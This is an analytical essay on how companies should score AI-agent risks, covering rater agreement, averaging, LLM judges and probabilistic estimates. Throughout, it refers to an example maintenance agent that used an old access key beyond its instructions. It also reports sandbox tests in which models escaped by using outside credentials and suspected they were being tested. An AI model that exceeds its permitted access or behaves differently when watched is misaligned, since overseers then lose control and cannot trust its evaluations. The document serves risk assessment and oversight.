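The likelihood score should change only a little, because agents in a cybersecurity test are invited to break into things, while the company's agent does maintenance. The company also can't work out a rate from the number of incidents unless it knows how many tests there were. But if a rater gave a 2, meaning less than one case a year, because the agent's first case looked like a fluke, that rater now has less reason to think it was one.

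People also dispute what caused the incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic blamed misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. An old access key in a configuration file is also a misconfiguration, and the raters have to assume that the key still works, so either explanation gives them a reason to expect more cases. The cause would matter much more to this score if they were rating the agent after the company had cancelled the key.

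If an agent can reach outside systems, the company should add that as a separate event instead of raising the impact score of this one. If all four scores rise by a point after a week of bad headlines, the most likely explanation is that the raters are alarmed.

A new model could easily matter more than the incidents. Anthropic ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The company's agent did something similar with the old key. If a supplier replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2, and the agent behaved at work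 as the models did in the test, the number of cases would fall by a factor of about 13, which would lower the likelihood rating by roughly one point.

But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the test. The raters could reasonably lower their best estimate by less than a factor of 13 and widen the range around it.

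### When the scale itself changes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how a published scale can change. Earlier versions had tiers of safeguards and required a stricter tier once a model reached a certain level of capability. The tiers depended on what a model could do, not on a combination of likelihood and impact, so they weren't four-factor scores. But people had to interpret the thresholds between them, just as raters have to interpret anchors.

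Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier framework on 24 February 2026. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said the pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed several times:

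| Version | Effective date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher threshold: it can dramatically speed up AI development |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same idea, with a clearer definition: AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
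| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also changed which risks the policy covers, dropping radiological and nuclear risks and adding sabotage by AI systems.

These changes make it hard to compare assessments over time. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later that threshold no longer existed, so any later finding of "not crossed" refers to a different threshold. To connect the earlier and later findings, Anthropic could assess the same old model under both wordings, as the company does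 with its fixed cases.

Changing even one threshold can make earlier and later ratings hard to compare. For example, Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot.

Anthropic makes its changes easy to find. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every version, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses changes to the thresholds separately from the risks. It is less clear how much evidence would change a verdict. thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, that readers can't tell what higher result would have triggered the threshold for biological weapons. If nobody specifies that result in advance, the standard can rise along with the results while its wording stays the same.

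What people are rating can change too. In November 2026, Anthropic said in that system card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for AI research, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the July wording covers progress that Anthropic observes *or expects*. The evidence was also close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling, so a small change in wording could decide the verdict.

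The consequences of a rating can also influence it. Williams and Freund report that crossing a threshold under the old policy could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare one crossed. The company's raters would be under similar pressure if a likelihood of 4 meant switching off the agent. If the company introduces such a rule between two ratings, it should record the rule next to the scale's version number.

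### Re-rating by calendar or by event

Curtis and Carey distinguish risks that need continual assessment, such as some market risks, from more static ones that a company can reassess periodically, or sooner if monitoring raises an alert. An AI agent can belong to both groups, because it may stay the same for months and then change overnight when the supplier updates the model.

Scheduled reviews alone are too slow to catch a model change. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a six-monthly review, the agent will do 12,000 jobs before anyone rates the new version. But reviews can also be too frequent. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

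Re-rating only after events creates a different problem, because scores will then tend to go up and stay up. Most events that get a company's attention are bad news, which leads people to raise scores, and a period without incidents doesn't prompt anyone to review them.

Anthropic now combines the two approaches. It publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require some assessments earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes his proposal, which would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally.

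For the maintenance agent, the company could re-rate everything every six months, including the fixed cases, and re-rate only the affected factors when something changes. A new model, tool or permission should trigger a re-rating before it goes live. A large change in the workload or the loss of a check should also trigger one, as should changes that lower the risk, such as the cancellation of the old key. After an incident, the raters may have to score the risk the same day so that the company can act, but they should score it again a month later, when they have more evidence and there is less news coverage.

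The regular review also lets the company take into account months with no known cases. If an unchanged agent completes 12,000 jobs without a known case, the 95% upper limit, by a common rule of thumb, is three cases in that period, or six in 24,000 jobs. Taken alone, that would support a likelihood rating of 3 at most. But if the checks catch only a third of cases, the limit rises to 18 in 24,000 jobs, which is a rating of 4.

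## Procedures that raise agreement, and when to stop scoring

The engineer gave a score of 24 and the security analyst gave 80 after reading the same page about the same agent. Several procedures can bring such ratings closer together. A team should start with the ones that clear up misunderstandings, because they take little effort and because averaging ratings works badly when the raters are answering different questions.

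### Scenarios, anchors and practice cases

Someone first describes the failure as a concrete event, in as much detail as a case in the agreement study. A colleague who knows nothing about the incident then marks every point where she had to guess, and the writer fills in those gaps. This takes perhaps an hour per failure.

The scores of nine Ontario physicists moved closer together after they rewrote their failures this way, though they also discussed them. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the scenario was too loose. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create malware with a language model's help, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. They wanted to know what defences to assume, and whether the model solved the exercise once or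 every time. For the easiest exercise, one group first answered 25%, 25.5% and 75%, an average of 42%. The researchers had told everyone that the probability without a model was 25%, so the 75% was probably a misreading. After five minutes of discussion, the 75% had become 30% and the group's average had fallen to 27%.

A narrow description raises agreement partly by excluding some cases. Five people may agree about an agent that finds an old access key and still disagree about agents that exceed their instructions in other ways, so the company needs more entries to cover the same range of failures.

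Raters also need anchors that leave little to interpret, and examples help. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) uses examples to rate how much harm a chatbot's reply would do if a patient acted on it. Telling the patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. For a new failure, the company would have to invent some of its examples, and whoever invents them partly determines the ratings in advance.

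Next, each rater scores two or three practice cases alone, then the raters compare results and ask for changes to any anchor they read differently. At least one case, such as a billing error with a full log, should have a known answer, because otherwise the raters may only learn to imitate whoever runs the session.

The evidence that practice raises agreement is weak. The payment-attack raters and the psychiatrists both practised first, but only the payment-attack raters agreed well. Neither study compared raters who had practised with raters who hadn't. A 90-minute practice session for five raters takes about a working day of their combined time, which seems reasonable for a scheme they will use for years.

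### Scoring alone before talking

Each rater then submits scores, a plausible range and a sentence explaining them before seeing anyone else's. This takes almost no effort and protects against a problem that Luttenton and colleagues describe, in which nobody wants to own a high score, so leaders negotiate likelihood and impact until the risk moves out of the highest-risk corner of the heat map. Only 20% of the people they surveyed reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions. Private scores at least record what each rater thought before the negotiation.

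Discussion is still useful, because one rater may know something the others don't. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one way to structure it, and is a variant of the Delphi method used in the survey of 272 AI experts. Experts discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to reach a consensus. An organiser combines the final answers mathematically.

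In the pilot, Murray and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each of five hacking exercises. Experts read the material and entered a private estimate in seven and a half minutes, discussed everyone's answers with a moderator for five, and spent the rest on a final estimate. They worked in two separate groups. For the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the published estimates were as follows:

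| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion brought the experts within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought such exercises were too tidy to resemble real malware development. With five experts, the wider gap could be chance. But if the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen its experts converge and had no sign that other experts, given the same material, would converge on a different answer.

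A consensus can hide disagreement because it replaces the individual scores and may depend on which argument someone happened to make first. A company with ten raters can guard against both problems by keeping the first-round scores and splitting the raters into two groups, but a company with five can only keep the scores.

Structured groups take more effort than a meeting. Of the 20 experts invited to the pilot, 11 accepted and seven finished. The session lasted two hours and paid $200 to participants who could accept payment. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Random order would fix this. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate, but nobody could check the answers in the pilot.

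### Averaging

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, where $r$ is the reliability of one:

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{R_k(1-r)}{r(1-R_k)}.$$

The psychiatrists' single-rater reliability was about 0.27 across all their scales. To reach 0.8 they would have needed

$$k=\frac{0.8\times0.73}{0.27\times0.2}\approx10.8,$$

or 11 psychiatrists instead of three. The number falls quickly if each rater is more reliable to begin with:

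| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |

Rating 30 new failures on four factors takes 1,320 scores with 11 raters and 480 with four. If better anchors could raise reliability from 0.27 to 0.5, the company would need 840 fewer scores each time it repeats the exercise. Few companies have 11 people who know a given AI agent, and adding people who don't know it may lower $r$.

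The formula treats raters as interchangeable people who make independent errors. If they share a bias, averaging preserves it, and the reliability figure gives no warning. Suppose that 17% of the variance in single scores reflects the real risk, 10% reflects misjudgments that all raters share about particular failures, and 73% is individual noise. Reliability counts the first two together, which gives 0.27. Averaging 11 raters cuts the noise to $73/11\approx6.6$, and reliability rises to

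$$\frac{17+10}{17+10+6.6}\approx0.80.$$

But the share that reflects real risk is only $17/33.6$, or about half. This could easily happen when raters have all read the same alarming story about AI agents.

Averaging also fails when people hold different values. Suppose six lawyers count customers' loss of privacy and score the agent's impact at 4, while five engineers count repair costs and score it at 2. The average is 3.1, which nobody on the panel believes. If next year's panel has three lawyers and eight engineers, the average falls to 2.5, even though neither the agent nor anyone's opinion has changed. The company needs someone with authority to decide whether privacy counts, so that all 11 can score the same thing.

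### Splitting a factor into observable questions

A company can replace the question of how hard a failure is to detect with narrower ones, such as whether a log records every use of an access key, whether an unfamiliar key sets off an alert, and whether an engineer reads alerts at weekends. *RAI Risk Assessment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends checklists and concrete measurements to make ratings more consistent, but gives no data on agreement.

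*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) takes this furthest, with 64 factors that an assessor can document. Impact factors include the number of users and the sensitivity of the data, and likelihood factors include data quality and past security incidents. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. A system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data therefore gets at least a 4 for the impact of a data leak.

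They argue that this makes ratings more consistent, but they report no test of agreement and say the framework still needs empirical validation. Their argument is plausible for facts such as the number of users. It is weaker for judgments about whether a factor is "relevant", because two assessors with the same evidence can disagree about whether it contributes to a risk. Suppose a score depends on four factors, and two assessors agree on each one 90% of the time, with disagreements independent and equally likely in either direction. They will give the same score only about 68% of the time, though their scores will nearly always be within a point of each other.

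The framework also has trouble with new failures. A factor such as the frequency of past incidents can't raise the score of something that has never happened, although other factors, such as a model's complexity, still can. And the suggested formula for the overall rating makes one judgment very powerful:

$$\text{risk}=\text{likelihood}\times\text{impact}\times\left(1-\frac{\text{control effectiveness}}{5}\right).$$

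If likelihood is 4 and impact is 5, raising the control rating from 4 to 5 lowers the risk from 4 to zero, as if the failure couldn't happen.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested agreement in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. Their BenchRisk scheme rates the danger that a benchmark (a standard test for language models) will mislead the people who rely on it. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 possible mitigations, and a reviewer decides whether each mitigation is present. For example, one failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. It has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3, so a "yes" for that mitigation is worth $0.8-0.8\times0.3=0.56$ points.

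Five of the paper's authors separately scored one benchmark, a test of social bias called BBQ. All five gave the same answer for 117 mitigations, one person dissented on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. By these counts, two reviewers picked at random would agree 79% of the time, but on nearly a quarter of the mitigations one changed vote could have reversed the majority.

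That is a modest result for people who helped build the scheme and were answering yes-or-no questions from public documents. McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to reviewers' mistakes or subjective judgments. A majority vote of the five reviewers generally matched the answers of one of BBQ's authors more closely than a single reviewer was likely to, which is some evidence that combining raters helps.

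The test covered only whether mitigations were present. Nobody measured whether people would independently choose a severity of 0.8 or a reduction of 0.7, because the scheme fixes those numbers in advance. Splitting a factor into questions often moves the hard judgments from the raters to whoever designs the form. This makes ratings more consistent and can be a sensible division of labour, but the designers should then have to show that they agree with one another.

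### Language models as raters

A language model can score hundreds of cases in an afternoon, so it seems an obvious way to get 11 raters cheaply. Doshi had three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) rate 1,200 chatbot replies to patients' questions. They looked for six kinds of risky language and scored the severity of each from 0 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha for the severity scores was as follows:

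| Kind of language | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions about treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| Advice involving high-alert drugs | 0.19 |
| Highest severity of any kind | 0.48 |

Doshi's explanation is that the first four categories have explicit cues in the wording, such as "400 mg" or "go to the ER", while the other two need clinical judgment. This is probably broadly right, but even for the two weakest categories the models had a list of high-alert drugs and a list of hedges, such as "might", that ruled out overconfidence. They still had to judge whether a reply mentioned warfarin as advice or as background, and whether a sentence amounted to a definite medical claim. A company that wants models to rate its AI failures should expect the same difficulty with a question like "did the agent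 exceed its authority?"

The models also differed in strictness. For overconfident claims in one chatbot's replies, Gemini's average severity rating was 0.27 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1.07. When Doshi compared a general chatbot with a medical one, Claude's severity ratings for overconfidence fell by 0.39 points, while the other two models' ratings barely changed. Doshi suspects that Claude may have favoured a hedged style like its own. It would therefore be unwise to use a model as the only rater of an agent built on it.

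All these figures measure agreement between models. Doshi was still calibrating the scale against clinicians' ratings, so the study can't show whether even the 0.71 for doses reflects good judgment. The three judges are small, older models, and newer ones may do better.

Repeated scores from one model shouldn't be counted as scores from separate raters. Doshi ran the judges at temperature zero, a setting at which a model picks its most probable next word every time. If the company ran one model that way ten times on the agent's case, it would get nearly the same score each time. Entering those ten scores in the Spearman–Brown formula would produce a high reliability, but they represent only one rater's opinion. Using three different models is better, though they may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

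The company can check whether a model is right on familiar failures, where logs give the true rate. It can check less for new failures, but it can still give the model the test it gives human raters, in which a case has ten times as many jobs. It should also reword the case without changing the facts and see whether the score changes. A model that passes would be useful for finding gaps in a scenario or flagging entries where it disagrees with the staff. The company has to record the model's version number in the register, because each new version should be treated as a new rater.

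### Probabilities instead of scores

The consultant Douglas Hubbard has long argued that companies should replace risk scores with probabilities and ranges of loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It breaks a scenario, such as criminals using a language model to attack companies, into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimate a most likely value and a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with a model of a given ability. A computer then draws random values from those ranges thousands of times, multiplying the four values each time, to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

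The case for numerical estimates is strong in principle. A probability of 30% means the same in every department. Regulators can also set limits on probabilities, as in US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical forecasts are also easier to check. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage stays flat, somebody has to explain why, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong.

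Scores can also hide the effect people want to measure. On COSO's probability scale, the pilot's baseline of 25% and group B's estimate of 33% both score 2, so the register would show no effect from AI.

The counterargument is that a number based on no data is still a guess. On the pilot's fourth exercise, the experts gave 33% or about 58%, depending on which room they were in. Multiplying several guesses increases the uncertainty. Suppose each of the four quantities could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the yearly loss is uncertain by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt4}=9$ in either direction. If one pessimistic expert made all four estimates, the errors could all point the same way, and the factor would be $3^4=81$.

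Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly, and they don't claim that their methodology works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports doubts that expert estimates can work for such new and technical questions. Experts are scarce, few know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and the procedures are expensive. Simulating experts with language models would cut the cost, but one such method had been shown to work only on structured tasks such as clinical classification, which are much less ambiguous than AI risk.

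Probabilities are still better than scores for most of the agent's risk, because they make disagreements between raters visible. If there are 12 incidents a year and deleting the database would cost $20 million, an analyst who thinks 1 incident in 100 deletes it expects to lose $2.4 million a year, while an engineer who thinks 1 in 1,000 does expects to lose $240,000. Readers can see that the estimates differ by a factor of ten and that the difference comes from the probabilities. They couldn't see this from impact scores of 3 and 2. Averaging the two estimates and reporting an expected loss of $1.32 million to the board would be a mistake, because it would hide the disagreement.

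A middle course is to use probability bands spanning orders of magnitude, much like the likelihood scale for the agent. Murray and colleagues describe another team's method that does this. It suits cases where people can tell one event a month from one a decade but can't tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance.

### When to withhold a score

Before the meeting, the risk manager can ask what the company would do at each plausible score. If it would cancel the old access key whether the likelihood is 2 or 4, the raters don't need to settle which it is. Other cases call for different entries:

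| What the independent ratings show | What to put in the register |
|---|---|
| Scores within one point, all on the same side of the threshold for action | The score |
| Two or three scores remain plausible and could lead to different actions | The range, and what evidence would narrow it |
| At least four of the five scores remain plausible, or raters can't agree on what counts as a case | "Not rateable yet" |
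| Raters agree on the facts but weigh the harms differently | Both ratings, and who will decide between them |
| Every plausible score leads to the same action, or harm would arrive before a review | The action, and any event that should set it off |

The cut-offs are judgment calls, and a company with longer scales would need different ones. Companies should apply them to each factor separately, since people may know how bad a failure would be but not how often to expect it.

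"Not rateable yet" is the most dangerous of these entries, because a busy reader may take it to mean "no known problem". Managers could also use it to avoid a high score. The company can prevent both by treating such an entry like one that has reached the threshold for senior attention. The entry needs an owner, a deadline, and the test or evidence that would make a rating possible. It also needs a limit on the system that stays in place until there is a rating, even if the deadline passes.

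A team can use triggers to decide when to act instead of rating how big a risk is. Luttenton and colleagues suggest starting with one important decision. The team describes a base case and a bad case, notes what would widen the range between them, and picks two signals that would require it to reconsider. It assigns someone to watch each signal and agrees on a response in advance. Luttenton and colleagues advise treating the first thresholds as working hypotheses and adjusting them after a trial period.

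A trigger works only if someone notices it. "The agent changes a forbidden record" is a poor trigger when such changes are hard to detect. A better one is an attempt to use a key that isn't on the agent's list, which happens earlier and is easier to log. Triggers also do little against a failure whose first case would be a catastrophe, so the company has to restrict the system beforehand.

### The register entry, before and after

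Suppose the five people in the example gave these scores when they first rated the agent:

| Rater | Likelihood | Impact | Detectability | Velocity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Security analyst | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Product manager | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Risk manager | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The old entry multiplies their averages. The new one uses the same scores and the same evidence.

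| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent acts outside its authorised scope in order to finish a task | Agent reads or changes data that its instructions do not allow it to use |
| Assumptions | None stated | 24,000 jobs in 12 months, same model and mix of jobs, old key still active |
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 2 to 4. One known case in 2,000 jobs, which fits anything from 0.3 to 67 cases a year |
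| Impact | 1.4 | 1 for repair costs, 3 if the law treats the access as a reportable breach. Lawyer to confirm by Friday |
| Detectability | 4.6 | 4 or 5. Engineer to test the live checks this week |
| Velocity | 2.8 | 2 to 4. Product manager to list every system that reads customer records before the billing run |
| Overall rating | 47 out of 625 | None |
| Action | Review in six months | Engineer cancels the old key today |
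| Triggers | None | Agent tries a key that isn't on its list: security analyst suspends it. Supplier changes the model: raters score it again before it goes live |

Raters can resolve three of the disagreements by looking up the answer or running a test. For detectability, the engineer can make 60 harmless unauthorised changes to dummy records and count how many the checks report within 24 hours. If the checks report none, the 95% upper limit on the share they catch is $1-0.05^{1/60}$, or about 4.9%, which is just low enough for a rating of 5. The test takes an afternoon of work and settles the rating for the factor on which hospital raters agreed least.

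Database deletion has a separate entry. It has never happened in 2,000 jobs, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about three in 2,000, or 36 a year. Likelihood scores from 1 to 4 all fit that range, so the entry is "not rateable yet". The impact is clearly a 5. The company doesn't need a likelihood score to remove the agent's permission to delete tables or to check that it can restore the database from a backup.

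Cancelling the key makes the new entry out of date, because its likelihood range assumes an active key. The raters have to score the agent again, and they have a much better reason to choose a low number than before.

The company can no longer sort its register by a single score. It can instead sort by the date of the next action, and use the top of each range to choose which failures to investigate first. Using the top of the range favours poorly understood failures, so they will fill the top of the list until someone gathers the evidence to move them down.
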